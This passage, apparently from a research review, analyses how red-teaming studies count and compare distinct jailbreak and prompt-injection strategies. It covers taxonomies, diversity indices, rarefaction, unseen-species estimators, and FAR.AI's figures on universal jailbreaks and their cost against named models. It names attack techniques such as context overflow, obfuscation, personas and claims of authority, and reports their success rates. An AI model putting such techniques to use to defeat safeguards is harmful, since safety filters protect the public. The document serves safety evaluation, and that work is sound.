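| *Guarding the Guardrails* | papers and 1,364 conversations | 7 families, 31 techniques at the next level |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | papers and about 600,000 prompts | 29 techniques |
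| Damianakis and Psounis | a theory of how models handle instructions, papers and public datasets | 6 classes, 34 techniques, 131 sub-techniques |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 16,854 prompts | 35 initial tactics, 5,688 clusters |

The number of categories depends little on the number of attacks. HackAPrompt collected about 36 times as many prompts as the WildTeaming researchers analysed, but its organisers listed 29 techniques, while the WildTeaming researchers counted thousands. Some of this difference may reflect real variety in the attacks, because HackAPrompt's participants all wanted one of two outputs, while the chatbot users in WildTeaming's data asked for many different things.

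The total can vary just as widely when the attacks stay the same. The labels on Damianakis and Psounis's 4,663 benchmark templates contain six classes, 33 techniques and 631 combinations of techniques, all correct counts of the same templates. Reporting that "20 strategies" worked against a model therefore tells readers very little without the list of strategies used for the count. FAR.AI's count of 67 primitives has the same limitation.

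### The case for coarse categories and for fine ones

People find it easier to agree on broad categories. Merging two categories can't reduce the share of attacks on which annotators agree, since any labels that matched before still match afterwards. Kappa can still fall, though, because chance agreement may rise faster. Damianakis and Psounis compared a language model's labels with a person's using micro-F1, which is twice the number of labels that both assigned, divided by the total number that the two assigned. If one assigns three labels and the other assigns two of the same three, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The model and the person scored 0.97 on the six classes and 0.92 on the 34 techniques.

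Broad categories also change less often. Maple and colleagues want to add leaves for new attacks without moving old ones, because otherwise a benchmark's results could change from one year to the next just because somebody reorganised the categories. Broad categories also contain more data. Sapienza's encoding family has six techniques and only 13 successes. If each success used just one technique, each technique would average about two successes, far too few to tell which works best.

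Fine categories are better for choosing repairs. Damianakis and Psounis's obfuscation class includes ciphers, translations, rewording and meaningless strings of characters. A filter that decodes ciphers does nothing about rewording, so a developer who hears only that "obfuscation" succeeded doesn't know what to fix.

Fine categories also make new attacks easier to notice. During HackAPrompt, ChatGPT often printed the required phrase but spoiled it by adding more text. One team realised that a very long input would use up nearly all the text the model could handle at once, leaving room for only a few words of reply. Schulhoff and colleagues gave this trick its own category, context overflow. The Sapienza researchers cite the same competition, but they put attacks that nearly fill the model's context under cognitive overload, a family they define as attacks that draw the model's attention away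 from its safety rules. The family also includes distracting instructions and requests disguised as maths problems. The HackAPrompt trick worked by cutting the reply short, not by distracting the model. In a count by family, it wouldn't stand out as new, and a developer might try to improve the model's attention instead of first trying the obvious fix, a limit on input length.

If the labels form a hierarchy, evaluators can label attacks at the finest level that people apply consistently and publish totals for every level above it. Anyone can merge fine labels later, but splitting a coarse label requires rereading the attacks.

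### Attacks that fit no category

Maple and colleagues leave out prompts that combine several techniques if none is clearly dominant. This makes their rule of one category per attack easier to follow, but the benchmark omits some of the combined attacks that real attackers use. When a new attack fits no category in their tree, they work out what is new about it, look for other attacks that use the same trick, and try adding a branch. They keep the branch only if it helps explain how attacks work.

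Damianakis and Psounis are stricter about their six classes. A new class must involve a mechanism that no existing class covers, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and call for a different kind of defence. These rules keep the taxonomy from filling up with one-off attacks, but they also mean that the first example of a new mechanism won't get its own class, even though it may be the attack a developer most needs to hear about.

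They compared their six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they set aside 709 of those categories for describing something other than how an attack is built, such as the attacker's goal. Their placement rules also count any attack that passes no other test as instruction manipulation, a class that already covers 99.2% of the benchmark templates, so a new mechanism could end up there unnoticed.

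The Sapienza researchers created two extra groups for conversations outside the seven families. In 110 conversations, students made the request without any technique, and 7 succeeded (6.4%). Another 51 relied mainly on strings of characters that earlier researchers had found by automated search, and 12 succeeded (23.5%). So data poisoning has the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2%, but the conversations using character strings succeeded more often.

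The second group could easily have gone in the encoding family, which already has a technique for short triggers, including ones found automatically. With those 51 conversations, the family would have had 25 successes in 190 conversations. Its success rate would have risen from 9.4% to 13.2%, moving it from last place to fourth, without any change in the attacks.

### When a model does the labelling

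Few teams can afford to have people read hundreds of thousands of prompts, so they often use language models for labelling. Three studies compared the results with human labels:

| Source | Labelling model | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulhoff and colleagues | GPT-4 | competition prompts | about 75% agreement |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | GPT-5, with the taxonomy in its prompt | 91 successful conversations | found 26% of the human labels at the family level and 20% at the next level |
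| Damianakis and Psounis | Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 prompt injections | micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques |

None of these figures corrects for chance, and the tasks differed. GPT-5 had to read a conversation up to the model's last reply and pick out the techniques likely to make the model comply, which is harder than listing every technique in the text. Even so, recovering a quarter of the human labels is far too little for counting strategies. The HackAPrompt study used GPT-4 to classify 1,000 prompts and find out which techniques were common. The paper's text and a figure caption name different techniques as the most common, excluding simple and compound instructions.

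Claude Opus 5.5 had a clearer task. It chose from a fixed list and had to quote the words that justified each label, and more than 99.5% of the quotations were in the text. The class score of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because instruction manipulation is almost always present. A labeller who assigned only that class to all 4,663 benchmark templates would score about 0.68. The 0.92 for techniques is more informative. However, the human labels came from the paper's first author, who helped design the taxonomy, so the score shows that the model applies the rules much as a designer intended, but not that two outsiders would agree.

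A model can also make the same mistake every time. Two runs of Claude on 64 records agreed almost perfectly on techniques, with a score of 0.97, but a consistent bias would also produce high agreement. The labels depended slightly on what else was in the prompt. When Claude labelled four or eight records at once, its agreement with its one-at-a-time labels was 0.94. The instructions can have a much larger effect. GPT-4 had explicit instructions to look for new tactics in the WildTeaming data, and a model with such instructions will probably find some even if the distinctions aren't useful.

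To test how much a count depends on the labeller, researchers could give the same sample to models from different companies and to people who did not help design the taxonomy. They could also include attacks built from a known list of techniques, as the PAP prompts were, and check whether the labeller finds roughly the right number. Damianakis and Psounis have not compared models from different families, but they have published every label with its supporting quotation, so other researchers could start with their data.

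## How can distinct jailbreaks be measured and compared fairly?

Even if evaluators agree on the categories, a plain count of strategies gives one that worked once the same weight as one that worked a thousand times, and the count tends to rise the longer people keep attacking. Researchers have borrowed remedies for both problems from ecology and survey statistics.

### Allowing for how common each strategy is

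Suppose two attackers each have 100 successes from four strategies. The first succeeded 25 times with each strategy. The second succeeded 97 times with one strategy and once with each of the other three. Counting distinct strategies gives both a score of four, although nearly all of the second attacker's successes came from one strategy.

The Gini-Simpson index separates them. If *p*ₖ is the share of successes that use strategy *k*, the index is

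*D* = 1 − Σ*p*ₖ².

The sum is the chance that two successes picked at random use the same strategy, so *D* is the chance that they use different ones. The first attacker scores 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the second scores 1 − (0.97² + 3 × 0.01²) = 0.06.

The index never reaches 1, which makes high values hard to compare. Ten equally common strategies score 0.90 and twenty score 0.95, so doubling the variety barely changes the result. The usual solution is to convert the index to an effective number,

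1/(1 − *D*) = 1/Σ*p*ₖ²,

which is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same index. It is 4 for the first attacker and 1.06 for the second, and it doubles from 10 to 20 in the other example.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) applied the index to a system that looks for prompt injections in AI agents. The system chooses a harmful consequence, a method of manipulation and a place to hide the injection, then writes and runs a test. Each combination of the three that succeeds at least once counts as one vulnerability. The researchers tried four language models as the attacker and reported the index for methods and for consequences. The effective numbers below follow from their figures.

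| Attacking model | Methods: index | Methods: effective number | Consequences: index | Consequences: effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.674 | 3.1 | 0.736 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.663 | 3.0 | 0.475 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.665 | 3.0 | 0.709 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.680 | 3.1 | 0.623 | 2.7 |

All four attackers had an effective number of about three methods, which means they were about as varied as if they had used three methods equally often. He and colleagues describe the variety of methods as consistently high, but they use entropy divided by its maximum, which measures how evenly the successes spread over the available categories and not how many categories there are. The attackers differed more in consequences, where Flash-Lite's effective number was half that of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

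The same experiments show why a success rate can't be used to measure variety. A version of the system that only followed up leads from an initial scan of the agent's tools succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 vulnerabilities. Another version, which only looked for new ones, succeeded in 40.0% of tests but found 81. The full system, which does both, succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96. Its advantage may be overstated, since each half can propose up to eight tests per round and the two together could have run twice as many.

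### Allowing for attacks that partly overlap

The Gini-Simpson index treats two attacks as either the same or entirely different. FAR.AI's variants often share some of their building blocks, or primitives, and differ in others. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number that gives partial credit:

1. Ignore any primitive that every variant contains.
2. For each pair of variants *u* and *v*, calculate ρᵤᵥ, the Jaccard similarity of their remaining primitives (the number they share divided by the number in either).
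3. Put these values in a square table **R**, with 1s on the diagonal.
4. Give each variant a weight *w*ᵥ, the estimated probability that it would pass both a quick screening and a full test.
5. Compute *N*eff = (Σ*w*)² / (**w**ᵀ**Rw**), where the denominator is the sum of *w*ᵤ*w*ᵥρᵤᵥ over all pairs, including each variant paired with itself.

The formula comes from survey statistics. Suppose someone takes a weighted average of several measurements, each with variance σ², and the correlation between measurements *u* and *v* is ρᵤᵥ. The variance of the average is

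σ² × **w**ᵀ**Rw** / (Σ*w*)² = σ² / *N*eff.

So *N*eff is the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average. If nothing overlaps, the formula reduces to (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which equals the 1/Σ*p*ₖ² above when the weights are the strategies' shares.

Take ten attacks with a weight of 1 each, so that (Σ*w*)² = 100.

| Overlap between the ten attacks | Denominator | *N*eff |
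|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every pair | 10 + 90 × 0.8 = 82 | 1.22 |
| Two unrelated groups of five, 0.8 within each group | 10 + 40 × 0.8 = 42 | 2.38 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

These results fit the intuition that ten slight variations on an idea count for little more than one. Adding more variations barely raises the effective number. If *n* equally weighted attacks all overlap by ρ, *N*eff is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At an overlap of 0.8, even a million attacks would have an effective number below 1.25.

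The weak point is the overlap measure, which weights every primitive equally. Suppose each attack has one core strategy, which carries the request, and four supporting primitives, such as a persona. Two attacks with different core strategies and the same four supports share four of six primitives, for an overlap of 0.67. Two attacks with the same core strategy and entirely different supports share one of nine, for an overlap of 0.11. Someone counting strategies would call the second pair the same attack, but the first pair has a much higher overlap.

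This could matter a great deal for FAR.AI's randomly built variants. If each of the 21 supporting primitives had an even chance of inclusion, two variants with different core strategies would typically share about five of roughly 20 primitives. An average overlap of about 0.25 would keep *N*eff around 4, even if all 23 core strategies worked.

A correlation should measure whether two variants tend to succeed on the same requests, and sharing primitives doesn't guarantee that. Evaluators could instead test both variants on the same requests and fill **R** with the observed correlation between their results. That would need more test data, but it wouldn't depend on how someone had divided the attacks into primitives.

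### FAR.AI's results

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the safeguards of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They built 1,000 variants by choosing primitives at random. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring primitives that tend to work. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly.

The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every variant on all 360 requests against four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers tested in three stages and dropped weak variants early. They did this separately for each model and domain.

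| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 (75%) |

A variant that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
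| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals count variants without accounting for similarity between them. The 385 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 represent at most 23 core strategies. With an exactly even split, each core strategy has 21 or 22 of the expert's variants, so Grok's 385 successes must involve at least 18 core strategies, and Gemini's 231 must involve at least 11. The lower bound is much weaker for the random variants, since as few as two core strategies could account for Grok's 63.

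Even "at least 18 core strategies" may overstate the variety. The red-teamer added the same proven primitives to many core strategies, so one persona could be responsible for successes with all 18. Timm and colleagues think the expert mostly sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. They cite a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets' success rates across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. This shows that both sets did best on the same combinations, though possibly for different reasons.

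The 75% threshold is stricter than it looks because the automated judge undercounts successes. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, it missed 23.6% of successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75% on average. In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 successes and accepted no failures, so an attack that always worked would average only 67%.

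Strong attacks may produce clearer answers, which the judge would miss less often, and ten expert variants did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it would be with a better judge. Missed successes probably don't explain the zeros for the Claude and GPT models. The researchers checked 100 random replies each from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found none.

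### Two different costs

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), leads with the claim that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This is the average cost per universal jailbreak, calculated by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Finding more near-copies lowers this average, even though an attacker who needs only one jailbreak gains nothing from the copies.

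Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak. Their imagined attacker takes variants in random order, tries each on eight requests, and runs a full test of 103 requests on any that work at least half the time. (A sample of 103 is just large enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence.) The attacker stops at the first variant that passes. The estimated cost is

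*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × *n*/Σ*w* × *N*ind/*N*eff.

Here *c* is the average price of a query, *s* is the average chance that a variant passes the screening, and *n* is the number of variants. The term in brackets is the average number of queries per variant, and *n*/Σ*w* is the number of variants the attacker expects to try. The last factor corrects for redundancy. *N*ind is the effective number with all overlaps set to zero, so the factor is 1 if the successful variants don't overlap and grows as they become more alike.

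By this estimate, a jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology, where the search found no jailbreaks. A Gemini jailbreak therefore costs more than $300 in every domain, despite the announcement. The two figures differ partly because average spending counts a jailbreak that works in any domain, while the corrected cost covers one domain at a time.

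### Does similarity make a jailbreak harder to find?

Timm and colleagues justify the redundancy factor by comparing the search for jailbreaks to looking for needles in a haystack. They liken ten near-identical jailbreaks to one slightly bigger needle, which should be harder to find than ten scattered ones. But near-identical jailbreaks are no harder to find for an attacker who tries variants in random order.

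Suppose *k* of *N* variants work. In a random order, the *k* successes divide the *N* − *k* failures into *k* + 1 stretches: one before the first success, one after the last, and the rest in between. All the stretches have the same expected length, (*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). Adding the successful draw itself, the attacker needs on average

(*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) + 1 = (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1)

draws. Similarity doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. With 10 successes among 1,000 variants, the answer is 91 draws whether the ten are near-copies or have nothing in common. For ten equally weighted successes that overlap by 0.8, however, the redundancy factor is 10/1.22, or 8.2. FAR.AI's formula would put the search at about 820 variants instead of 100.

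An attacker would need to try about 16 of FAR.AI's random variants to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, regardless of how similar the successful variants are to each other.

Redundancy increases the number of attempts an attacker needs if the attacker tries similar variants one after another. Suppose the 1,000 variants form 100 families of ten, and the ten successes are either all in one family or spread across ten families.

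| Order in which the attacker tries variants | Average draws if one family has all ten successes | Average draws if ten families have one each |
|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 91 | 91 |
| All of one family, then all of the next | 496 | 87 |
| One from each family, then a second from each | 51 | about 91 |

The middle row fits the needle comparison, and it may describe people who keep adjusting a favourite idea before trying another. In the last row, redundancy shortens the search, because the attacker only has to reach the right family once. No single multiplier covers all these cases, and for the random-order attacker in FAR.AI's calculation, the multiplier is 1.

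Similarity can also matter before anyone knows which attacks work. If ten similar variants tend to succeed or fail together on a new model, all ten are more likely to fail than if their outcomes were independent. This is a reason to consider *N*eff, but similarity here affects the chance of any success, which the cost formula takes as given.

The mistake affects the dollar amounts but probably not the ranking, since Grok was also cheaper to break by average spending. FAR.AI's sensitivity analysis varies the screening, the thresholds and the confirmation test but keeps the redundancy factor throughout, so it can't show how much that factor contributes to the estimated cost.

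### Comparing equal numbers of successes

An effective number deals with the first fault of a plain count. The second fault is that someone with more successes has had more chances to show a new strategy. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large catch and a small one. They solve it with rarefaction, which estimates how many species the large catch would have contained if it had been as small as the other.

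For example, attacker A has ten successes, seven with one strategy and one each with three others. Attacker B has four successes, two with one strategy and one each with two others. A has used four strategies and B three. But a random draw of four of A's ten successes always includes the common strategy, because only three successes don't use it, and has a 40% chance of including each rare one. The draw therefore contains an average of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2 strategies, compared with B's three, so B shows more variety for the same number of successes.

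Song and colleagues used rarefaction to evaluate CoFiBreak, their model for writing varied jailbreaks. They collected successful conversations from CoFiBreak and five other attackers on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They shuffled each attacker's successes, counted the distinct strategies found after one success, two successes and so on, and averaged the counts over 80 orderings.

The strongest rival was SEMA, a model trained only to succeed. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6, and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Equalising the successes was important because, with ten attempts per request, CoFiBreak succeeded against Claude on 52.8% of the requests and SEMA on 24.5%. CoFiBreak would therefore probably have led an unadjusted count of strategies even if its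 attacks had been no more varied.

The ratios depend on how the researchers labelled the strategies, using a dictionary of 397 entries from an earlier paper. For each message, software found the 20 closest entries, and GPT-4o mini picked those that applied, with a quotation for each. CoFiBreak's training had rewarded variety on a separate list of only seven strategies, so it had not simply learned to produce the entries later used to score it.

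But one conversation can have many labels. CoFiBreak's training can reward it for adding a neglected strategy to one message of an attack that already works. An attacker that uses more strategies in each conversation will lead at any number of successes, even if all its conversations are alike. To check for this, researchers could also compare attackers at equal numbers of labels.

Some dictionary entries also describe the request more than the strategy, such as the one for asking where to obtain illegal goods. All the attackers faced the same requests but didn't succeed on the same ones, so an attacker that succeeded on a wider range may have collected more of these labels. The finding that CoFiBreak is more varied than SEMA is still fairly convincing because the lead is large against all three models, but the claim that it has twice as many ideas is less convincing.

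### Scoring an attacker with its own list

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents a harder case, in which the same taxonomy is used both to generate attacks and to score them. The system uses the classification of prompt injections from their earlier paper, with six classes, 34 techniques and now 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, it first tries a standard injection. If that fails, a language model writes one injection for each sub-technique in turn. When one of these fails, the same model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the injection, up to three times. The system stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario.

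The researchers measured variety by technique coverage, the number of techniques that appear in at least one successful injection. They compared this full sweep with a second version of AutoPI, which only rewrites the standard injection, and with three other attackers. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, Climbing the Hill uses a specially trained attacking model, and AutoDojo has a language model improve injections by trial and error. All five attacked Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and booking travel.

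| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques in all successes | Techniques in 98 successes | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, rewriting only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 | 9.7 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 | 5.9 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, on three of four parts | 21 | 18.9 | 3.4 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full sweep but covered ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes involved a claim of authority.

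AutoPI's lead in coverage could be an artifact of the scoring, because AutoPI tries every technique on the list that the researchers then use to score it. Among other precautions, the researchers hid the source of each injection from the labeller, Claude Opus 5.5. It read only the text, in three separate runs, and a technique counted if at least two runs found it. Only 78% of the injections from the sweep were labelled with the technique AutoPI had been trying to use, so the labels don't simply reproduce the list of techniques it attempted.

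Second, they compared equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5, because many of AutoPI's 31 techniques appear in only a few successes and a random sample of 98 often misses them. The standard injection also produced 98 of AutoPI's successes, all from one template. Excluding the scenarios that the standard injection broke, and with 132 successes each, AutoPI leads by 26.0 techniques to 20.8.

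Third, they used a measure that doesn't involve the taxonomy. They replaced the attacker's goal in each injection with a placeholder, embedded the text, and calculated the Vendi score. This is another effective number,

exp(−Σλᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosine similarities after dividing every entry by the number of attacks. They add up to 1 and show how the variety divides among independent directions. The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and equals the number of texts if they are all at right angles.

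AutoPI and PIMiner tied on this score at 9.7. With a second embedding model, PIMiner led with 13.9, against at most 11.8 for AutoPI. AutoPI led with both embedding models only after the researchers left out the scenarios that the standard injection breaks. The independent check therefore supports the claim that AutoPI's own injections are unusually varied, but not the claim that its complete set of successes is more varied than PIMiner's.

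The Vendi score and FAR.AI's *N*eff are both effective numbers, but their values can't be compared with each other. For the ten attacks that all overlap by 0.8, *N*eff is 1.22 and the Vendi score is 2.38. For the two groups of five, *N*eff is 2.38 and the Vendi score is 3.88. Small differences count for more in the Vendi score, so readers need the formula to interpret a published effective number.

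Hiding the source also doesn't fix the list's omissions. If PIMiner succeeded with an idea missing from the taxonomy, its score wouldn't reflect that, and AutoPI's score wouldn't suffer if it never tried the idea. Scoring all the attackers with somebody else's taxonomy would be a better test, much as Song and colleagues scored CoFiBreak with a dictionary not used in its training. Damianakis and Psounis leave other taxonomies to future work.

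### Small samples and combined techniques

AutoPI's results against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, show how easily small samples can mislead. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI covered between 25% and 400% more classes than the three other attackers. It covered five classes, while Climbing the Hill covered four and the other two attackers covered two and one. Each attacker had only four to six successes, and the standard injection accounts for four of AutoPI's six.

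On the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's 41 public scenarios, comparing equal numbers of successes reverses the ranking of PIMiner and AutoPI. With eight successes each, PIMiner has 16.9 techniques and AutoPI has 8.8. PIMiner's injections combine about five techniques each, while AutoPI's have fewer than two, so eight PIMiner injections carry far more technique labels.

The researchers also measured how much two successes by the same attacker differ, using 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their techniques. AutoPI again scores higher, at 0.90 to PIMiner's 0.75. But short lists of techniques are less likely to overlap, so this measure favours AutoPI much as the other comparison favours PIMiner. Both comparisons are accurate, since PIMiner's few successes contain more techniques in total, while AutoPI's have less in common with one another.

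Comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes also leaves out how many attempts each one needed. On AgentDojo, AutoPI's rewriting version had found all 20 of its techniques by the 100th attempt per scenario, when the full sweep had found 24. By the 529th, the sweep had found 31 and the rewriting version still had 20. A test that stopped at 100 attempts would have shown the sweep leading by four techniques instead of eleven. Evaluators can plot the number of strategies against attempts as well as successes, so that readers can compare attackers at the number of attempts they care about.

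## Can the number of undiscovered strategies be estimated?

A developer who has dealt with every strategy found in a contest will want to know how many the contest missed. Ecologists have formulas for estimating how many species a survey missed, and software testers have borrowed them. The formulas are easy to apply to jailbreaks, but the estimate depends heavily on how strategies are categorized, and attackers violate most of the formulas' assumptions.

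### Why a running total of successes doesn't help

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of successful attacks on each model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena against the number of attempts. The lines are roughly straight for all 13 models, so attacks kept succeeding at about the same rate. They conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack.

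A straight line on a plot of cumulative successes against attempts doesn't show whether participants kept finding new strategies. If one attempt in 30 succeeds throughout a contest, the line looks the same whether every success uses a new strategy or all of them reuse the first one.

Some bends in the Arena's curves do point to reuse. The curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 turn sharply upward around the time participants found templates that worked in many scenarios. A flat stretch can also be misleading. The curve for SecAlign 70B levels off midway through the contest only because the model was temporarily unavailable.

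To see whether discovery is slowing, evaluators need a running count of the distinct strategies that have succeeded. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) comes close to providing one. It records the dates of 30,552 distinct prompt injections that a web-browsing agent encountered in real use between September 2025 and September 2026, and labels each by attack type, placement and goal. By the end of 2025, the data contained 481 distinct combinations of these labels. The next three quarters added 42, 72 and 19 new combinations, for a total of 614.

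The paper argues that this growth doesn't come from collecting more injections, because the number collected per quarter did not rise steadily. But each quarter adds to the sample, which by itself tends to raise the count. The fall from 72 to 19 is also hard to interpret without comparing equal numbers of injections, as rarefaction does. An old strategy aimed at a new goal also counts as a new combination.

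Other published curves measure something other than the number of strategies nobody has tried. SABER, the method in Microsoft's *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, uses a small number of attempts per request to predict the success rate after many more. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the chance of having found at least one jailbreak after trying one strategy, two strategies and so on.

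### Learning from the rare finds

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he went back. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) traces the problem to this question. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

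*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species", brought these methods to software testing. It treats each test input as an animal and the program behaviour that input triggers as the animal's species. Its central hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide the information about those still missing. If a tester has seen many behaviours only once, there are probably others that the tester just missed.

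For jailbreaks, the animals are successes and the species are strategies. Let *n* be the number of successes, *S* the number of strategies among them, *f*₁ the number of strategies seen exactly once, and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success uses a new strategy is

*f*₁/*n*.

This is because, if we remove each success from the data in turn and compare its strategy with those that remain, the strategy is new in exactly *f*₁ of the *n* cases.

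The estimate is slightly too high on average, because this check uses *n* − 1 successes instead of *n*. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated software with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples. The "upper bound" in their title therefore holds only on average, and a developer with a single sample could easily get an estimate that is too low.

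A second formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of strategies, including those nobody has found:

*S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), or *S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2 if *f*₂ is zero.

The first version is easiest to understand if all *N* strategies are equally common and each turns up λ times on average. Then about *N*e^−λ strategies never appear, *N*λe^−λ appear once, and *N*λ²e^−λ/2 appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives *N*e^−λ, which is the number missed. Real strategies are not equally common, and the missing ones tend to be rarer than those seen once or twice, so the formula gives too low a total. This is why *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on gaps in machine-learning testing, describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound.

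### The same successes in coarse and fine categories

Suppose a contest produces 500 successful jailbreaks. One team sorts them into 27 strategies, of which 6 appear once and 3 appear twice. Another team sorts the same jailbreaks into 300 fine clusters, of which 180 contain one jailbreak and 50 contain two.

| | 27 strategies | 300 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next success is new | 6/500 = 1.2% | 180/500 = 36% |
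| Estimated total | 27 + 36/6 = 33 | 300 + 32,400/100 = 624 |
| Expected new finds in the next 500 successes | about 4 | about 138 |

The last row uses an extrapolation formula from Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*. If *f*₀ is the estimated number of undiscovered strategies, another *m* successes should reveal

*f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁/(*nf*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*]

of them. The first team would conclude that the contest had found most of what there was to find, while the second would conclude that it had found less than half. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic.

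*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) finds the same effect in real data when it applies both formulas to items extracted from language-model output. Fine grouping inflates the number of items seen once. When the paper merges items with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.25, the totals stabilize at about 191 for one task and 550 for another.

The Arena's 27 published strategies don't give a credible estimate of how many remain undiscovered, because the organisers reached that list by condensing nearly 1,000 clusters, which would have merged or dropped any idea that only a few people had tried. Good–Turing and Chao1 both depend on strategies seen only once or twice, and the list has none. Its rarest strategy, emotional manipulation, appears in 1,152 attempts and, at a success rate of 1.6%, in about 18 successes. Good–Turing therefore puts the chance of a new strategy at zero,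 and Chao1 gives a total of 27, the number already listed.

At the other extreme, an automated attacker may store very few examples. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that PIMiner, the attacker that builds its library in advance, found seven strategies. Two of them supplied 79 of its roughly 99 stored examples, and two others had one each. Good–Turing therefore gives about a 2% chance that the next example would use a new strategy. Chao1 gives a total of eight or nine strategies, depending on whether any strategy has exactly two examples, but this estimates only how many PIMiner would eventually list in its own terms. When Damianakis and Psounis used their own taxonomy to label PIMiner's successes in a separate experiment, they found 22 techniques.

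Even if everyone agrees on the categories, the 1.2% in the table applies only to successful attempts by this contest's participants. At the Arena's overall success rate of 3.2%, 500 successes would take about 15,600 attempts, so roughly one attempt in 2,600 would succeed with a new strategy. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the same fraction has a different meaning if the reports come from users than if they come from a fuzzer. A criminal group with its own methods might use a new strategy in far more than 1.2% of its successes.

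### Counting people instead of prompts

Both formulas assume that successes are independent draws from the same pool. Butterflies of one species gather in the same places, so Eriksson suggests treating each day's catch, rather than each specimen, as the independent unit. In a jailbreak contest, the natural equivalent is the participant. If one person uses a template 63 times, counting successes makes the template look common, although only one person found it.

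Chao2 makes this change. Let *Q*₁ be the number of strategies that exactly one participant found, and *Q*₂ the number that exactly two found. The estimated total is

*S* + *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂), or *S* + *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1)/2 if *Q*₂ is zero.

The full version multiplies the added term by (*m* − 1)/*m*, where *m* is now the number of participants. This makes almost no difference with several hundred people. Chao2 also works when attacks use several strategies at once, because it depends only on whether each participant used each strategy.

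The Arena's five universal templates provide a small example. One participant each found four of them, nine participants found the fifth, and nobody found one in a pair. Chao2 gives

5 + (4 × 3)/2 = 11.

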